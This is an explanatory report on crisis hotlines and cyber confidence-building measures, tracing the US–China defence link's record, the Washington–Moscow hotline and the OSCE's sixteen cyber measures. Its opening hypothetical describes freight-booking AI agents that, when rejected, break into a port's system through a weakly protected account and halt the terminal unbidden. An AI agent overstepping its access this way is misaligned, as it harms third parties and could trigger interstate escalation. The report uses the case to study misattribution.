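# Cyber confidence-building measures and AI crisis hotlines between states

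## What a crisis channel between states is for

A crisis channel is any standing arrangement for urgent messages between governments, whether a phone line, a text link, a staffed centre or a contact list. Rival states set these up in calm times so that, when something goes wrong, each can ask the other what happened before it acts on a guess. The best known is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963. A hotline is a crisis channel that two governments reserve for direct, urgent contact with each other. The idea has since spread to other rivals and other dangers. The United States and China agreed on a telephone link between their defence leaderships in 2008, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) began work on measures for cyber incidents in 2012. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing announced a channel for AI incidents, according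 to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Suppose a freight company in Texas uses AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to book and track containers. One night a Chinese port's booking system rejects a shipment. The agents look for another way in, find a maintenance account with a weak password, and begin altering records in the system that tells the cranes which container goes where. The system locks up and the terminal stops. Nobody at the company ordered this or has noticed it yet. The port's engineers see intruders who came from American servers, used a working account, stole nothing and asked for no ransom. The Chinese leadership has perhaps a few hours to decide whether the United States has attacked the port and whether more attacks are coming.

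This is an AI incident, an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected conduct causes or threatens serious harm. The danger is misattribution, which means blaming the wrong actor or taking an accident for a deliberate act. Beijing would identify the right country but mistake its intention. More forensic work at the port would be of limited help, because the logs there record what the agents did but not whether anyone intended it. The Chinese scholar Xiao Qian describes the same worry in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University. Xiao warns that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack, and that this ambiguity could itself destabilise a crisis.

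Cyber incidents posed this difficulty before AI agents existed. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) gives several reasons: states hire outsiders so they can deny involvement, intruders plant clues that point to someone else, and code a state places in a rival's network for use in a war is hard to tell from code placed there for spying.

Misattribution can quickly lead to escalation. Beijing might disable an American port in reply. Washington, still unaware of the freight agents, would see an unprovoked attack and retaliate. Each government would be acting reasonably on what it knew. Pleil notes, however, that no known false-flag operation, in which one actor imitates another, has so far escalated a conflict. The argument for crisis channels therefore rests on how bad a single failure could be and how little a channel costs.

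### Telling and talking

In those few hours the US government could notify Beijing, consult with it, or both. Notification means telling another government that an incident has happened, without negotiating about it. The US government might tell Beijing that an American company's software is inside a Chinese port's system, that no official ordered this, that the company is shutting the software down, and which addresses it used. Consultation is a meeting or exchange that one state requests to clear up an incident with another. In a consultation, Beijing might want the company's logs, an explanation of why the agents behaved as they did, and compensation.

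A notification can be a few lines long and go out before anyone has all the facts, while consultation needs people who understand the subject and have permission to discuss it. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists notification procedures and post-incident consultation as separate functions. Many states have named a point of contact for cyber incidents, an official or office that receives messages about them from other states.

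All of these are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as sharing information or naming a contact, that make a state's conduct easier for others to interpret. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an agreement between the Eastern and Western blocs, first formally set out the aims of such measures. The measures are not legally binding, though Pleil points out that states often honour them because a public breach damages their reputation. They also cannot stop a war that someone wants. If the United States had really attacked the port, a contact list would be of no use to Beijing, and a reassuring message would do harm.

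Cyber measures also lack the inspections that many Cold War measures had. An observer can count tanks or photograph a missile site, but malware is easy to copy and has no comparable physical presence. A state that opened its networks to inspectors would also show them its weak points. Pleil reports that states have adopted cyber measures without any dedicated means of verification. A government that receives a message about a cyber incident must therefore judge it largely by what it already thinks of the sender.

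### Four forms of channel

Channels differ in how fast they work, how much the people at each end can decide, and how much those people know about the issue. No type of channel does well on all three.

| Form | Speed | Authority | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' line | Minutes to transmit, often hours to compose | Highest: a leader can order forces to stop | Low, unless advisers are in the room |
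| Staffed centre | Minutes, day and night | Low: staff pass on and clarify | High within its subject |
| Contact list | Minutes to days, depending on who picks up | Varies with the office a state has named | Technical or diplomatic, again depending on the office |
| Regular dialogue | Weeks or months between meetings | Middling: delegates follow instructions | High, with time to prepare |

A president could promise Beijing that no attack is under way, but would probably not know what a freight-booking agent is or whether the company has stopped it. The hotline also excludes the people who might know. Miller (2020) observes in *Nuclear Hotlines* that the US–Russian hotline bypasses the normal policy process by design and can leave most of the government and the military uninformed for a time.

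To try to fill that gap, Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals, staffed around the clock. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the heads of government kept the hotline, while the centres handled the notifications required by arms control and other confidence-building agreements. Because these notifications are routine, an urgent message reaches staff who already handle messages from the other side.

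A contact list is the easiest form to set up and to extend to dozens of states, but as the port case shows, the named official may be asleep or may have changed jobs. A regular dialogue is far too slow to help when a port has stopped. It is useful earlier, for settling what counts as an incident and what a notification should contain, so that states don't have to argue about it during one. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the US–China dialogue on AI in such terms, as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

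### The six steps of a warning

Whatever the form, a warning has to pass six steps, in order, before it does any good.

1. **The sender's government learns of the incident.** In the port case the company must first notice what its agents did and then tell Washington, which its lawyers may advise against.
2. **It decides to speak.** A notification admits that American software caused the damage. Some officials will want to wait until they are sure.
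3. **The message reaches someone.** The line must work, and a person must be at the other end.
4. **That person may answer.** An official who hears the message may have no permission to reply. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, argue that officials in the Chinese system avoid contact with Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days.
5. **The recipient's government believes the message.** "Nobody ordered this" is also what a guilty government would say.
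6. **Conduct changes.** Beijing holds back its reply, or the two sides work together to get the agents out of the port.

Better equipment helps mainly with the third step.

### The Washington–Moscow link

The first hotline came out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba and the two superpowers came close to war. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive. Miller recounts that Kennedy's advisers at one point had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev in front of them. The strategist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, had already suggested a direct link to American officials in 1958. In December 1962 the United States submitted a proposal, quoted in FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, suggesting that the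 link might serve in a military crisis moving too fast for "normal consultative procedures". The two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963, and the link opened on 30 August. The agreement, reproduced in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), made each government responsible for keeping the link running and for delivering messages promptly to its own leader. Those duties go only as far as the third step, and each leader could still choose whether to reply.

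The Moscow-Washington hotline carried text between teleprinters in the Pentagon and Moscow. There was never a red telephone in the Oval Office. Each side wrote in its own language, and the other side translated. Early proposals had been for a telephone, but *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) explains that the planners feared hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslation, and judged the teleprinter a calmer medium. The Los Angeles Times (1985) wrote that a leader's tone of voice might sound threatening when the leader was only impatient or had heartburn.

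Estimates of how often leaders have used the hotline depend on what one counts. Simon and Simon find 11 known episodes during the Cold War. Freeman and McFarland write of "dozens of times", which fits if they mean messages, since one war in 1967 produced 20. The Arms Control Association notes that neither government has released an official list. Any judgment of how well the hotline worked therefore rests on the few cases that have become public. Christian Ruhl, writing in Lawfare in 2024, sees a similar difficulty in assessing crisis communications generally, because most are classified and nobody can know what would have happened without the hotline.

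The best documented case is the Six-Day War of June 1967, in which Israel, backed by the United States, fought Jordan and two countries Moscow had armed, Egypt and Syria. At different points within a month, the hotline between Washington and Moscow succeeded, went unused and made matters worse.

On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship in the Mediterranean. American movements towards the scene could have looked to Moscow like the United States entering the war. President Johnson sent word over the hotline, and Simon and Simon report that the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, first learned of the attack that way. US embassy channels also carried the news. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. The warning passed all six steps. It resembles the port case because it involved a sudden event that could plausibly be read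 as hostile, and a short factual message sent ahead of that reading.

In the three weeks before the war, by contrast, the two leaders exchanged letters only through ordinary diplomatic channels, even as Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping and war grew more likely by the day. The link worked throughout, but the second step failed because neither leader chose to use it.

On 10 June, with Israeli forces advancing in Syria, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten "necessary actions", including military ones, unless Israel stopped. Johnson responded by ordering the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. He was calmer in his written replies, telling Kosygin that Israel had accepted a ceasefire and was about to stop. The fighting ended that day, though Miller attributes this partly to Israel having already taken the ground it wanted.

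The speed of the link also had drawbacks. The Soviet leadership had sent an intelligence officer to sound out an American official over lunch about how Washington would react if Moscow intervened, but Simon and Simon write that by the time the two men met, it was too late to affect events. Even with a fast link, messages could be delayed before they were sent. On 6 June, about ten hours passed between the Soviet leadership's decision on a message and its transmission.

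When a channel goes quiet, outsiders cannot easily tell which step failed. Chinese officials did not take American calls over the defence telephone link during the balloon crisis of February 2023. The National Interest's *Hotline Diplomacy is No Cold War Relic* described phones ringing in empty rooms, while Freeman and McFarland describe a refusal. The first account puts the failure at the third step, and the second puts it later, with a government that knew of the call and did not want it. The right remedy depends on which step failed. A second cable or a night shift helps if nobody was at the desk, and a duty on companies to report accidents helps if the sender's government did not know about one, but neither helps if a minister has already decided not to answer.

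## The US–China defence telephone link, 1998–2026

During the balloon incident of February 2023, Washington asked to talk over the encrypted defence telephone link, and Beijing refused. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman announced the refusal within days, as Jiang reported in *China rejects US' phone call proposal* (2023). This and similar episodes have given the link a reputation as a hotline that Beijing never answers. The link's record is sparser and more mixed than that reputation suggests. Several of the best-known silences happened before the link existed, or on embassy telephones and ships' radios. Chinese leaders did take the call on one occasion, when they seem to have thought an American attack might be close.

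### Two agreements in 1998

On 19 January 1998 the two defence chiefs signed what officials call the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, the first standing arrangement between the two militaries. Its text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, provides for an annual meeting of two or three days, with an admiral or general leading each delegation. Working groups of specialists can study particular topics. The two sides can also hold a special meeting on a specific concern, but only if both agree, so either government can refuse one about an incident it doesn't want to discuss. Either side can leave the agreement on three months' notice.

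The Hudson Institute has criticised the agreement because, unlike a similar one between Washington and Moscow, it has no procedures for forces that meet unexpectedly. On this point, the 1998 text only suggests that delegates might discuss how ships should communicate when they meet.

A line for the two leaders followed in April 1998. Freeman and McFarland trace it to negotiations that began after the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996. Pacific Forum's *Another "hotline" with China isn't the answer* dates the line to 1997, when President Clinton said at a press conference with the Chinese leader, Jiang Zemin, that it would make it easier to confer "at a moment's notice". *Executive Agreements Database*, by Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, records that the governments signed the formal agreement in Beijing on 29 April 1998.

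The first test came about a year later, in May 1999, when NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington called the bombing an accident. Clinton tried to telephone Jiang, who refused the call for several days, and China suspended military contacts. Freeman and McFarland list this as a failure of the leaders' channels, but they do not specify whether Clinton's staff used the new secure line or an ordinary one. Neither does the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, which also mentions Clinton's unanswered attempts.

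In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft near the Chinese island of Hainan, and the damaged American plane landed there with its crew aboard. Freeman and McFarland write that the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher. Pacific Forum says American calls went unanswered for 24 hours, and quotes John Keefe, who worked at the embassy, on "the day of phone calls not returned". The two figures may measure different things, since the first is for one call to one ministry and the second is for American calls in general. All of these were embassy calls, and neither president used the leaders' line during the incident.

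In *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren’t Talking Much Anymore*, Haenle (2021), a former China director at the White House, writes that direct intervention at the top eventually eased the tension, rather than working-level crisis channels. He adds that the officials at either end of such channels often lack the authority to negotiate.

### The link opens

American defence officials proposed a line between the two militaries in the early 2000s. They raised it again at talks in Washington in April 2005, as AFP reported in *US presses China to install military-to-military crisis hotline* (2005). A senior US official said then that the Chinese had previously set aside the idea of a permanently staffed telephone link. In 2007 China destroyed a satellite in a weapons test, and later that year it refused to let American warships shelter in Hong Kong ahead of a storm. President Bush raised the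 hotline with President Hu Jintao that September, according to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*, and the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, discussed it on a visit to China in November.

The two sides signed the agreement in Shanghai on 29 February 2008, and it took effect the same day, according to a U.S. Department of State treaty list. *China, US agree on military hotline* (2008), from China's state news agency Xinhua, said the link would give defence and military leaders instant contact on major issues, "especially in emergencies". The Chinese ministry did not publish the details.

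Gates made the first call that April. *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (Baker, 2008) reports that he spoke briefly to General Liang Guanglie, congratulated him on becoming defence minister, and talked about avoiding miscalculation.

David Sedney, the Pentagon official who negotiated the agreement, recalls in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* that Chinese staff answered American test calls and thanked Americans who rang with congratulations on a Chinese holiday. If the caller raised anything more sensitive, the staff promised to check and call back when their leadership was ready to talk, but then, Sedney says, "Nothing would happen."

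Sedney's account is the best available evidence of where calls over the link tend to stall. The equipment worked and someone was at the desk, so these calls completed the third of the six steps of a warning, reaching a person. They stopped at the fourth because that person could not respond. A successful test call is therefore poor evidence of how the link would work in a crisis, because the person at the desk can handle a test without a superior's approval.

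In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded the USNS *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship, in the South China Sea and demanded that it leave. Kristen Gunness, who was then advising the head of the US Navy, told Fortune that when American officials called, "No one answered. It just rang." The two militaries spoke about 24 hours later. Haenle, who was working at the White House at the time, remembers the incident as a success because direct dialogue with the Chinese military helped to resolve it. Both recollections can be accurate if the dialogue came after the unanswered calls. Neither of them says which line the Americans used, but it may have been the defence link, since Gunness made her remark in a discussion of it.

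### How the two sides arrange a call

The link had no published procedure for its first seven years. The two governments wrote one in stages, starting with two non-binding memoranda announced in November 2014. Earlier that year, the United States had indicted Chinese hackers with alleged ties to the Chinese military, and China had walked out of a joint working group on cybersecurity.

One memorandum set rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air. The other, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Notification of Major Military Activities Confidence-Building Measures Mechanism*, originally had two annexes. Under the first, each side tells the other about new defence white papers, strategies and speeches. Under the second, each may invite the other to watch exercises, with a written invitation at least eight weeks ahead. Neither annex dealt with troop movements or missile tests, and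 neither was any use in an emergency. But the memorandum did name the Office of the US Secretary of Defense and the Foreign Affairs Office of the Chinese defence ministry to handle notifications, and it committed them to an annual review.

In September 2015 the governments added an annex on crises. *China, US seal deals on defense* (China Daily, 2015) quotes a Chinese defence ministry spokesman as saying that the annex would regulate how the two sides notify each other of a military crisis over the hotline. A companion annex covers aircraft that meet in flight, and the USC US-China Institute (2015) has published it with its signing dates. The link also gained video in 2015.

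The text of the crisis annex, also available from the USC US-China Institute, sets out how a call should come about:

1. The office on the calling side sends a written proposal. It states whether the call will be by voice, by video or on an ordinary unsecured phone, who wants to speak to whom, and why. It also gives a preferred time and an alternative.
2. The other side replies in writing within 24 hours, and the reply may be yes or no.
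3. If the official whom the caller asked for is unavailable in a crisis, another can stand in. If the two sides cannot find a time that suits both officials, either side can put forward someone more junior.
4. The officials speak, preferably within 48 hours of the first proposal.
5. Once a year the two offices go over the circumstances of every proposed call.

If the link is down, the two sides should consider an ordinary phone.

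Under the annex, the side that wants a routine call must give 48 hours' notice. The annex attributes this rule to the 2008 agreement, but makes an exception: "During a crisis, a call may be requested without advance notice." The period for replying is 24 hours. Accounts of the link often mention a 48-hour rule, but some describe it as the time for a response. Fortune says the other side has "48 hours and up" to respond, while noting that nothing stops leaders from talking at once. The Jamestown Foundation describes a 48-hour response window that slows every stage of arranging a call, and concludes that China's only hotline without one is on the Indian border. The confusion probably arose because 48 hours is also the annex's preferred limit for completing a call.

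On paper, Washington can ask for a crisis call at any moment. But the annex sets no shorter deadline for replying in a crisis, so Beijing could take a full day to respond without breaking the rules, which would be too long in the case of the stopped port.

Beijing could also decline a call, because the two governments agreed only on a way to request one, with no duty to accept. The annex is voluntary, and a written refusal within 24 hours is one of the two replies it provides for. American officials have nonetheless often spoken of declined calls as if China had broken an agreement.

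It is also unclear what counts as a crisis. The annex takes its scope from the 2008 agreement, whose details the Chinese ministry did not disclose when it signed. Chen (2023) argues in *A Crisis in Communication* that the two governments should keep the hotline for true emergencies. That would be easier if they shared a public definition of an emergency.

### From the drone to the balloon

The first opportunity to use the procedure came in December 2016, when a Chinese naval vessel seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. The American crew radioed to ask for the drone back, and the Chinese crew acknowledged the messages and then ignored them. Freeman and McFarland conclude that neither side seems to have used the defence link, as does Pacific Forum. The incident is therefore some evidence of how the two militaries behave at sea, but it apparently did not test the hotline.

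The two militaries kept adding communication arrangements even as actual contact between them shrank. In August 2017 their senior officers signed a joint staff dialogue mechanism, which put three-star officers in the Pentagon and the Chinese military headquarters in direct contact. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command said the mechanism was intended to reduce the risk of miscalculation. Haenle counts 41 military exchanges in 2014 and fewer than 20 a year under President Trump. The Trump administration contributed to the decline by abandoning a high-level security dialogue in 2019, two years after the two governments had set it up.

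The defence link's clearest success came in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese officials worried that Trump might create a crisis with China before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the link to tell his Chinese counterpart that no crisis was coming. Freeman and McFarland give part of the credit to Track 2 talks (unofficial talks between experts or former officials of rival states), through which the Pentagon had learned of the Chinese worries. Without these talks, Milley might not have known about the misunderstanding.

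On 29 October, the day before Milley's call, Beijing publicised an earlier American message to the same effect. Reuters (2020) reported that a defence ministry spokesman, Wu Qian, said the United States had no intention of creating a military crisis. Washington had also denied a report about a possible drone attack. Chinese leaders evidently thought the message worth repeating, though Wu's statement doesn't prove that they believed it.

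In the same week, the two militaries held the first meeting of a Crisis Communications Working Group, by video. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, and his Chinese counterpart had agreed in a call earlier that year to develop systems for crisis communication. The two sides had been building such systems since 1998. At the October meeting they agreed on the importance of mechanisms for "timely communication during a crisis", according to the Pentagon summary relayed in Republic World's *US, Chinese military hold talks on crisis communication*.

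The goodwill did not last until the new year. The Chinese military declined to attend the annual maritime consultations that the two sides had scheduled for 14 to 16 December, as U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *PLA a ‘No-Show’ for Operational Maritime and Aviation Safety Dialogue* (2020) announced. ("PLA" stands for the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces.)

#### The wrong general

President Biden took office in January 2021, and by May his defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, had asked three times to speak with General Xu Qiliang. Xu was a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that runs the armed forces. Unnamed American officials told the Financial Times that China had turned down all three requests.

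According to Beijing, Austin had asked for the wrong person. Guo and Liu (2021), in *Accusation of China rebuffing military talks with US 'aims to shift blame'*, quote Chinese experts who said that the US defence secretary's counterpart was China's defence minister, then Wei Fenghe. One said the request for Xu was "not on an equal basis", and the experts accused Washington of using leaks to pressure China. A Chinese source gave Chan the same explanation (*China rejected Lloyd Austin's phone calls*). According to a later report in The San Juan Daily Star, the state-run Global Times also claimed that China had offered Austin a conversation with the defence minister soon after he took office.

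Washington based its case on Xu's power, since he outranked Wei. An American official quoted in the American Foreign Policy Council's *Beijing Rebuffs Pentagon Requests for Austin-Xu Talks* called the commission's vice chairman "the appropriate counterpart". Washington also had a precedent, since Xu had met an earlier defence secretary, James Mattis, in 2018.

Each side had a reasonable point. Wei was Austin's equal by title, but a Chinese defence minister mostly conducts diplomacy and does not command forces. A call to him might well have gone through and settled little. If China did make the offer that Global Times described, though, Austin could have had a conversation in early 2021 and preferred to wait for a better one. Haenle doubts that protocol was the only reason, because the two governments settled a similar dispute before diplomats met in Tianjin that summer. Asia Times (2021)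 reported that the Pentagon was still trying to arrange a call after the third refusal.

Unlike the calls of 2001 and 2009, these requests did not follow an incident. But Beijing did object to hotlines more generally at this time. Tan Kefei, a defence ministry spokesman, said Washington should not claim to want a hotline while it "keeps boosting its military presence" in the region.

The silence ended on 27 August 2021, when Michael Chase, a deputy assistant secretary at the Pentagon, held a secure video conference with Major General Huang Xueping over the defence link. The Centre for China Analysis and Strategy's *First military contact between US and China took place on August 27* describes this as the first contact on managing risk between the two militaries since Biden took office seven months earlier. Both men ranked well below the people Austin had been arguing about.

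#### Taiwan and the balloon

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Freeman and McFarland report that Austin and Milley both tried and failed to reach their Chinese counterparts, but do not say which line the two men used. China then cut off dialogue with the United States in several areas, including military talks. By February 2023 some of the other talks had restarted, but the military talks had not (Ruwitch 2023).

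Military talks were already suspended when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off the US coast on 4 February 2023. The Vibes' *China refused call with Pentagon chief on day of balloon downing* (2023) reports that the Pentagon said it had asked for a secure call between Austin and Wei "immediately after taking action". Austin was asking for the defence minister, as Beijing had wanted in 2021, so the choice of counterpart was no longer grounds for objection.

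China gave a different reason for refusing. On 9 February Tan Kefei called the shooting-down of what China described as a civilian airship "irresponsible and seriously wrong". The ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Ely Ratner, a US assistant secretary of defence, told a Senate committee that week that the difficulty of reaching the Chinese military was "really dangerous".

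Both governments agree that the request for the balloon call arrived, so that case does not fit the description of phones ringing in empty rooms given by Kurt Campbell, Biden's coordinator for the region. Pacific Forum had quoted his description in 2022, before the balloon call. It may fit the *Impeccable* incident better.

| Date | Occasion | Who called, and by what route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
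| May 1999 | Bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Clinton to Jiang; line not specified | No conversation for several days |
| April 2001 | Air collision near Hainan | US embassy to Chinese officials by ordinary telephone | Silence of 12 or 24 hours, depending on the account |
| March 2009 | USNS *Impeccable* | US to Chinese military; possibly the defence link | Contact after about 24 hours |
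| December 2016 | Seized underwater drone | Ship to ship by radio; defence link apparently unused | Chinese crew acknowledged the messages, then ignored them |
| Autumn 2020 | Chinese fear of a pre-election crisis | Milley to his counterpart; **defence link** | Answered |
| Early 2021 to May | No incident | Austin to Xu, three requests; line not specified | Refused; lower-level talks on 27 August |
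| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Austin and Milley to their counterparts; line not specified | Not reached; China cut military talks |
| February 2023 | Balloon | Austin to Wei; **defence link** | Refused |

Only two of these eight cases clearly involved the defence link, and Beijing took one call and declined the other. The *Impeccable* case might be a third, but that is still too few to estimate a success rate. The evidence for a broader pattern of delay is stronger, because delays occurred on every kind of line and at every level, from a ship's radio to the president's telephone. A different telephone would probably have changed little in most of these cases.

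The list probably also makes the channels look worse than they are. Haenle points out that incidents two militaries resolve quietly stay out of the headlines, and that American and Chinese officers met regularly until at least 2019 to review unsafe encounters. Pacific Forum reports that the defence link was regularly used for routine business. Nobody outside the two governments knows how many small misunderstandings those contacts resolved. But if the link had often worked in serious crises, American officials would have had good reason to mention it when asking Beijing for more channels, and the only example that comes up is from the autumn of 2020.

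### Contacts since November 2023

Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to restore military communication when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, about 15 months after China cut it. The two militaries held a video call before the end of the year. Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* quotes Wu Qian on the call's "positive and constructive outcomes". Defence policy talks resumed in January 2024 and working-level maritime talks in April. Austin then spoke by video with Dong Jun, the new defence minister, according to the U.S. Department of Defense.

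The two presidents had also agreed that theatre commanders, the officers in charge of forces in a whole region, would talk by telephone again. The first call came ten months later, in September 2024, when Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, spoke to General Wu Yanan of China's Southern Theatre Command, whose area includes the South China Sea. The two sides had arranged the call well in advance, and the Jamestown Foundation found no record of a standing hotline at that level between China and any other country. At lower levels, at least six hotlines connect Chinese and Indian battalion and brigade commanders on the two countries' disputed border, so they can ring each other as soon as a scuffle starts.

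The recovery was uneven. In November 2024 Dong declined to meet Austin. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) described this as the first breakdown in a year. Maritime consultations still went ahead in Shanghai in April 2025. The Watch judged that the talks of 2024 and 2025 had not produced a reliable crisis link, and quoted Campbell's complaint that China had resisted "even basic rules of the road". That complaint overstates the lack of written rules, because the two governments wrote down rules for encounters in 2014 and 2015, but it is easier to defend as a criticism of compliance.

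On 31 October 2025, the day after Trump met Xi, Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Dong in Malaysia. Hegseth raised American concerns about Chinese activity in the South China Sea and around Taiwan, according to Al Jazeera's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels, Hegseth says* (2025). In early November he announced that the two countries would set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate". Some reports went beyond his announcement, such as Militarnyi's *U.S. and China to Establish ‘Red Phone’ Between Militaries to Avoid Conflicts*. Freeman and McFarland called the announcement a ritual unlikely to have any practical effect. The two militaries already had a secure line, with video and a written procedure, and Hegseth did not explain what a new channel would add.

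Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two sides were discussing ways to improve their military communication channels, according to sources cited in The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026). Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September, their second summit of the year according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments agreed there to "accelerate work on military crisis communications", alongside the new channel for AI incidents. This committed them to continue negotiating, 18 years after the defence link was set up.

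The first visible result was a meeting of the crisis communications working group in Washington on 2 and 3 November, led by Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei for the Chinese side. They discussed "additional channels" and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which drew on the Pentagon's statement. Washington describes the group as annual, but Beijing counts this as its fourth meeting. If the count starts with the video conference of October 2020, the group has met four times in six years.

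China's account of the meeting came ten days later, in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). A defence ministry spokesperson, Chen Xi, said the two sides had discussed how to carry out what the presidents had agreed and how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. When reporters asked whether the US defence secretary and the American commander in the Pacific would soon visit China, Chen answered that the two defence establishments were coordinating on dialogues at different levels.

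## Cyber confidence-building measures agreed between rivals, 2012–2016

While American and Chinese defence officials were writing rules for calls on their telephone link, diplomats and police officials were setting up separate crisis channels for cyber incidents. Between 2012 and 2016, the members of the OSCE agreed on sixteen confidence-building measures, the United States and Russia on three communication lines between their officials, and the United States and China on a cybercrime hotline. The channels connect different people and suit different kinds of incident, but none of the published texts sets a deadline in hours for answering an urgent question.

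### Why cyber incidents seemed to need their own measures

Older confidence-building measures dealt mostly with armies. A state would announce a large troop movement in advance, or let foreign officers watch an exercise, so that its neighbours could tell the exercise from an invasion. The OSCE had crisis procedures for military activities, but Pleil notes that they do not transfer easily to cyber incidents. Unlike a moving army, malicious code has no obvious owner, and other states cannot see even roughly where it is going.

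Besides planting false clues, intruders may work through machines that someone else broke into first. Pleil describes how one group can exploit another's attack infrastructure. Investigators can then trace an intrusion to the right servers and still blame the wrong party.

Code can also spread further than its author intended. An intelligence agency may aim a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, at one ministry, and days later the worm may disable hospitals in a country that has no part in the dispute. That country's government knows only that its hospitals have stopped working. Pleil considers such spread most dangerous when politics are already tense and nobody knows whose code it is.

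According to Pleil, many governments also do not seek clarification about suspected cyber activity, either because they cannot establish who was responsible or because they would rather not accuse anyone in public. The suspected government then gets no chance to explain.

Officials gave similar reasons at the time. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*, a fact sheet from June 2013, presented the new lines to Moscow as a way to keep a misunderstood cyber incident from causing a crisis. The American delegation to the OSCE went further in 2016 and called sophisticated cyberattacks "virtually untraceable". A contact list would be of little use if that were literally true, because the victim would not know whom to call. The measures make most sense when the victim has a plausible suspect and wants to hear from that government before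 responding.

### How 57 states agreed on sixteen measures

The OSCE has 57 participating states in Europe, Central Asia and North America, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States but not China. On 26 April 2012 its Permanent Council, where the participating states take decisions, created a working group to draft measures for cyber incidents. The decision (No. 1039, in the OSCE's *Élaboration de mesures de confiance*, 2012) gave the group until the end of July for preliminary proposals and aimed to adopt a set of measures within the year.

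The group missed its target by about a year. The Council adopted the first eleven measures in Kyiv on 3 December 2013, in Decision No. 1106. The meeting lasted ten minutes, according to the OSCE's official record, *Special Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2013), so the delegates had evidently negotiated the measures beforehand. The Council adopted five more on 10 March 2016, in Decision No. 1202. The OSCE's record of that meeting, *1092nd Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2016), sets out all sixteen. The OSCE calls the first eleven transparency measures and the last five co-operative measures.

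| No. | Adopted | What the states agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2013 | Share their views on cyber threats |
| 2 | 2013 | Help their national agencies to cooperate and exchange information |
| 3 | 2013 | Hold consultations to reduce the risk of misperception and conflict |
| 4 | 2013 | Share what they have done to keep the internet open, interoperable, secure and reliable |
| 5 | 2013 | Use the OSCE as a forum for dialogue, good practice and training |
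| 6 | 2013 | Work towards laws that let police and other agencies share information in time |
| 7 | 2013 | Share their cyber strategies, policies and the way they organise the work |
| 8 | 2013 | Name a point of contact and keep the details current |
| 9 | 2013 | Share lists of the terms they use, with definitions |
| 10 | 2013 | Exchange views over OSCE platforms, including its Communications Network |
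| 11 | 2013 | Send experts to meet at least three times a year |
| 12 | 2016 | Hold workshops and other exchanges on reducing the risk of conflict |
| 13 | 2016 | Run activities that support protected channels and clarify how to handle requests |
| 14 | 2016 | Promote partnerships between governments and companies |
| 15 | 2016 | Work together across borders to protect critical infrastructure |
| 16 | 2016 | Encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly, and share the remedies |

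The working group operated by consensus, so any participating state, large or small, could have held up a measure it disliked. Having compared cyber measures in several organisations, Pleil concludes that drafters looked for wording that everyone could accept and left the details of implementation for later. The OSCE texts bear this out. Even the organisation's name for the subject, "cyber/ICT security", was a compromise, because states disagreed about terminology. (ICT stands for information and communication technologies.)

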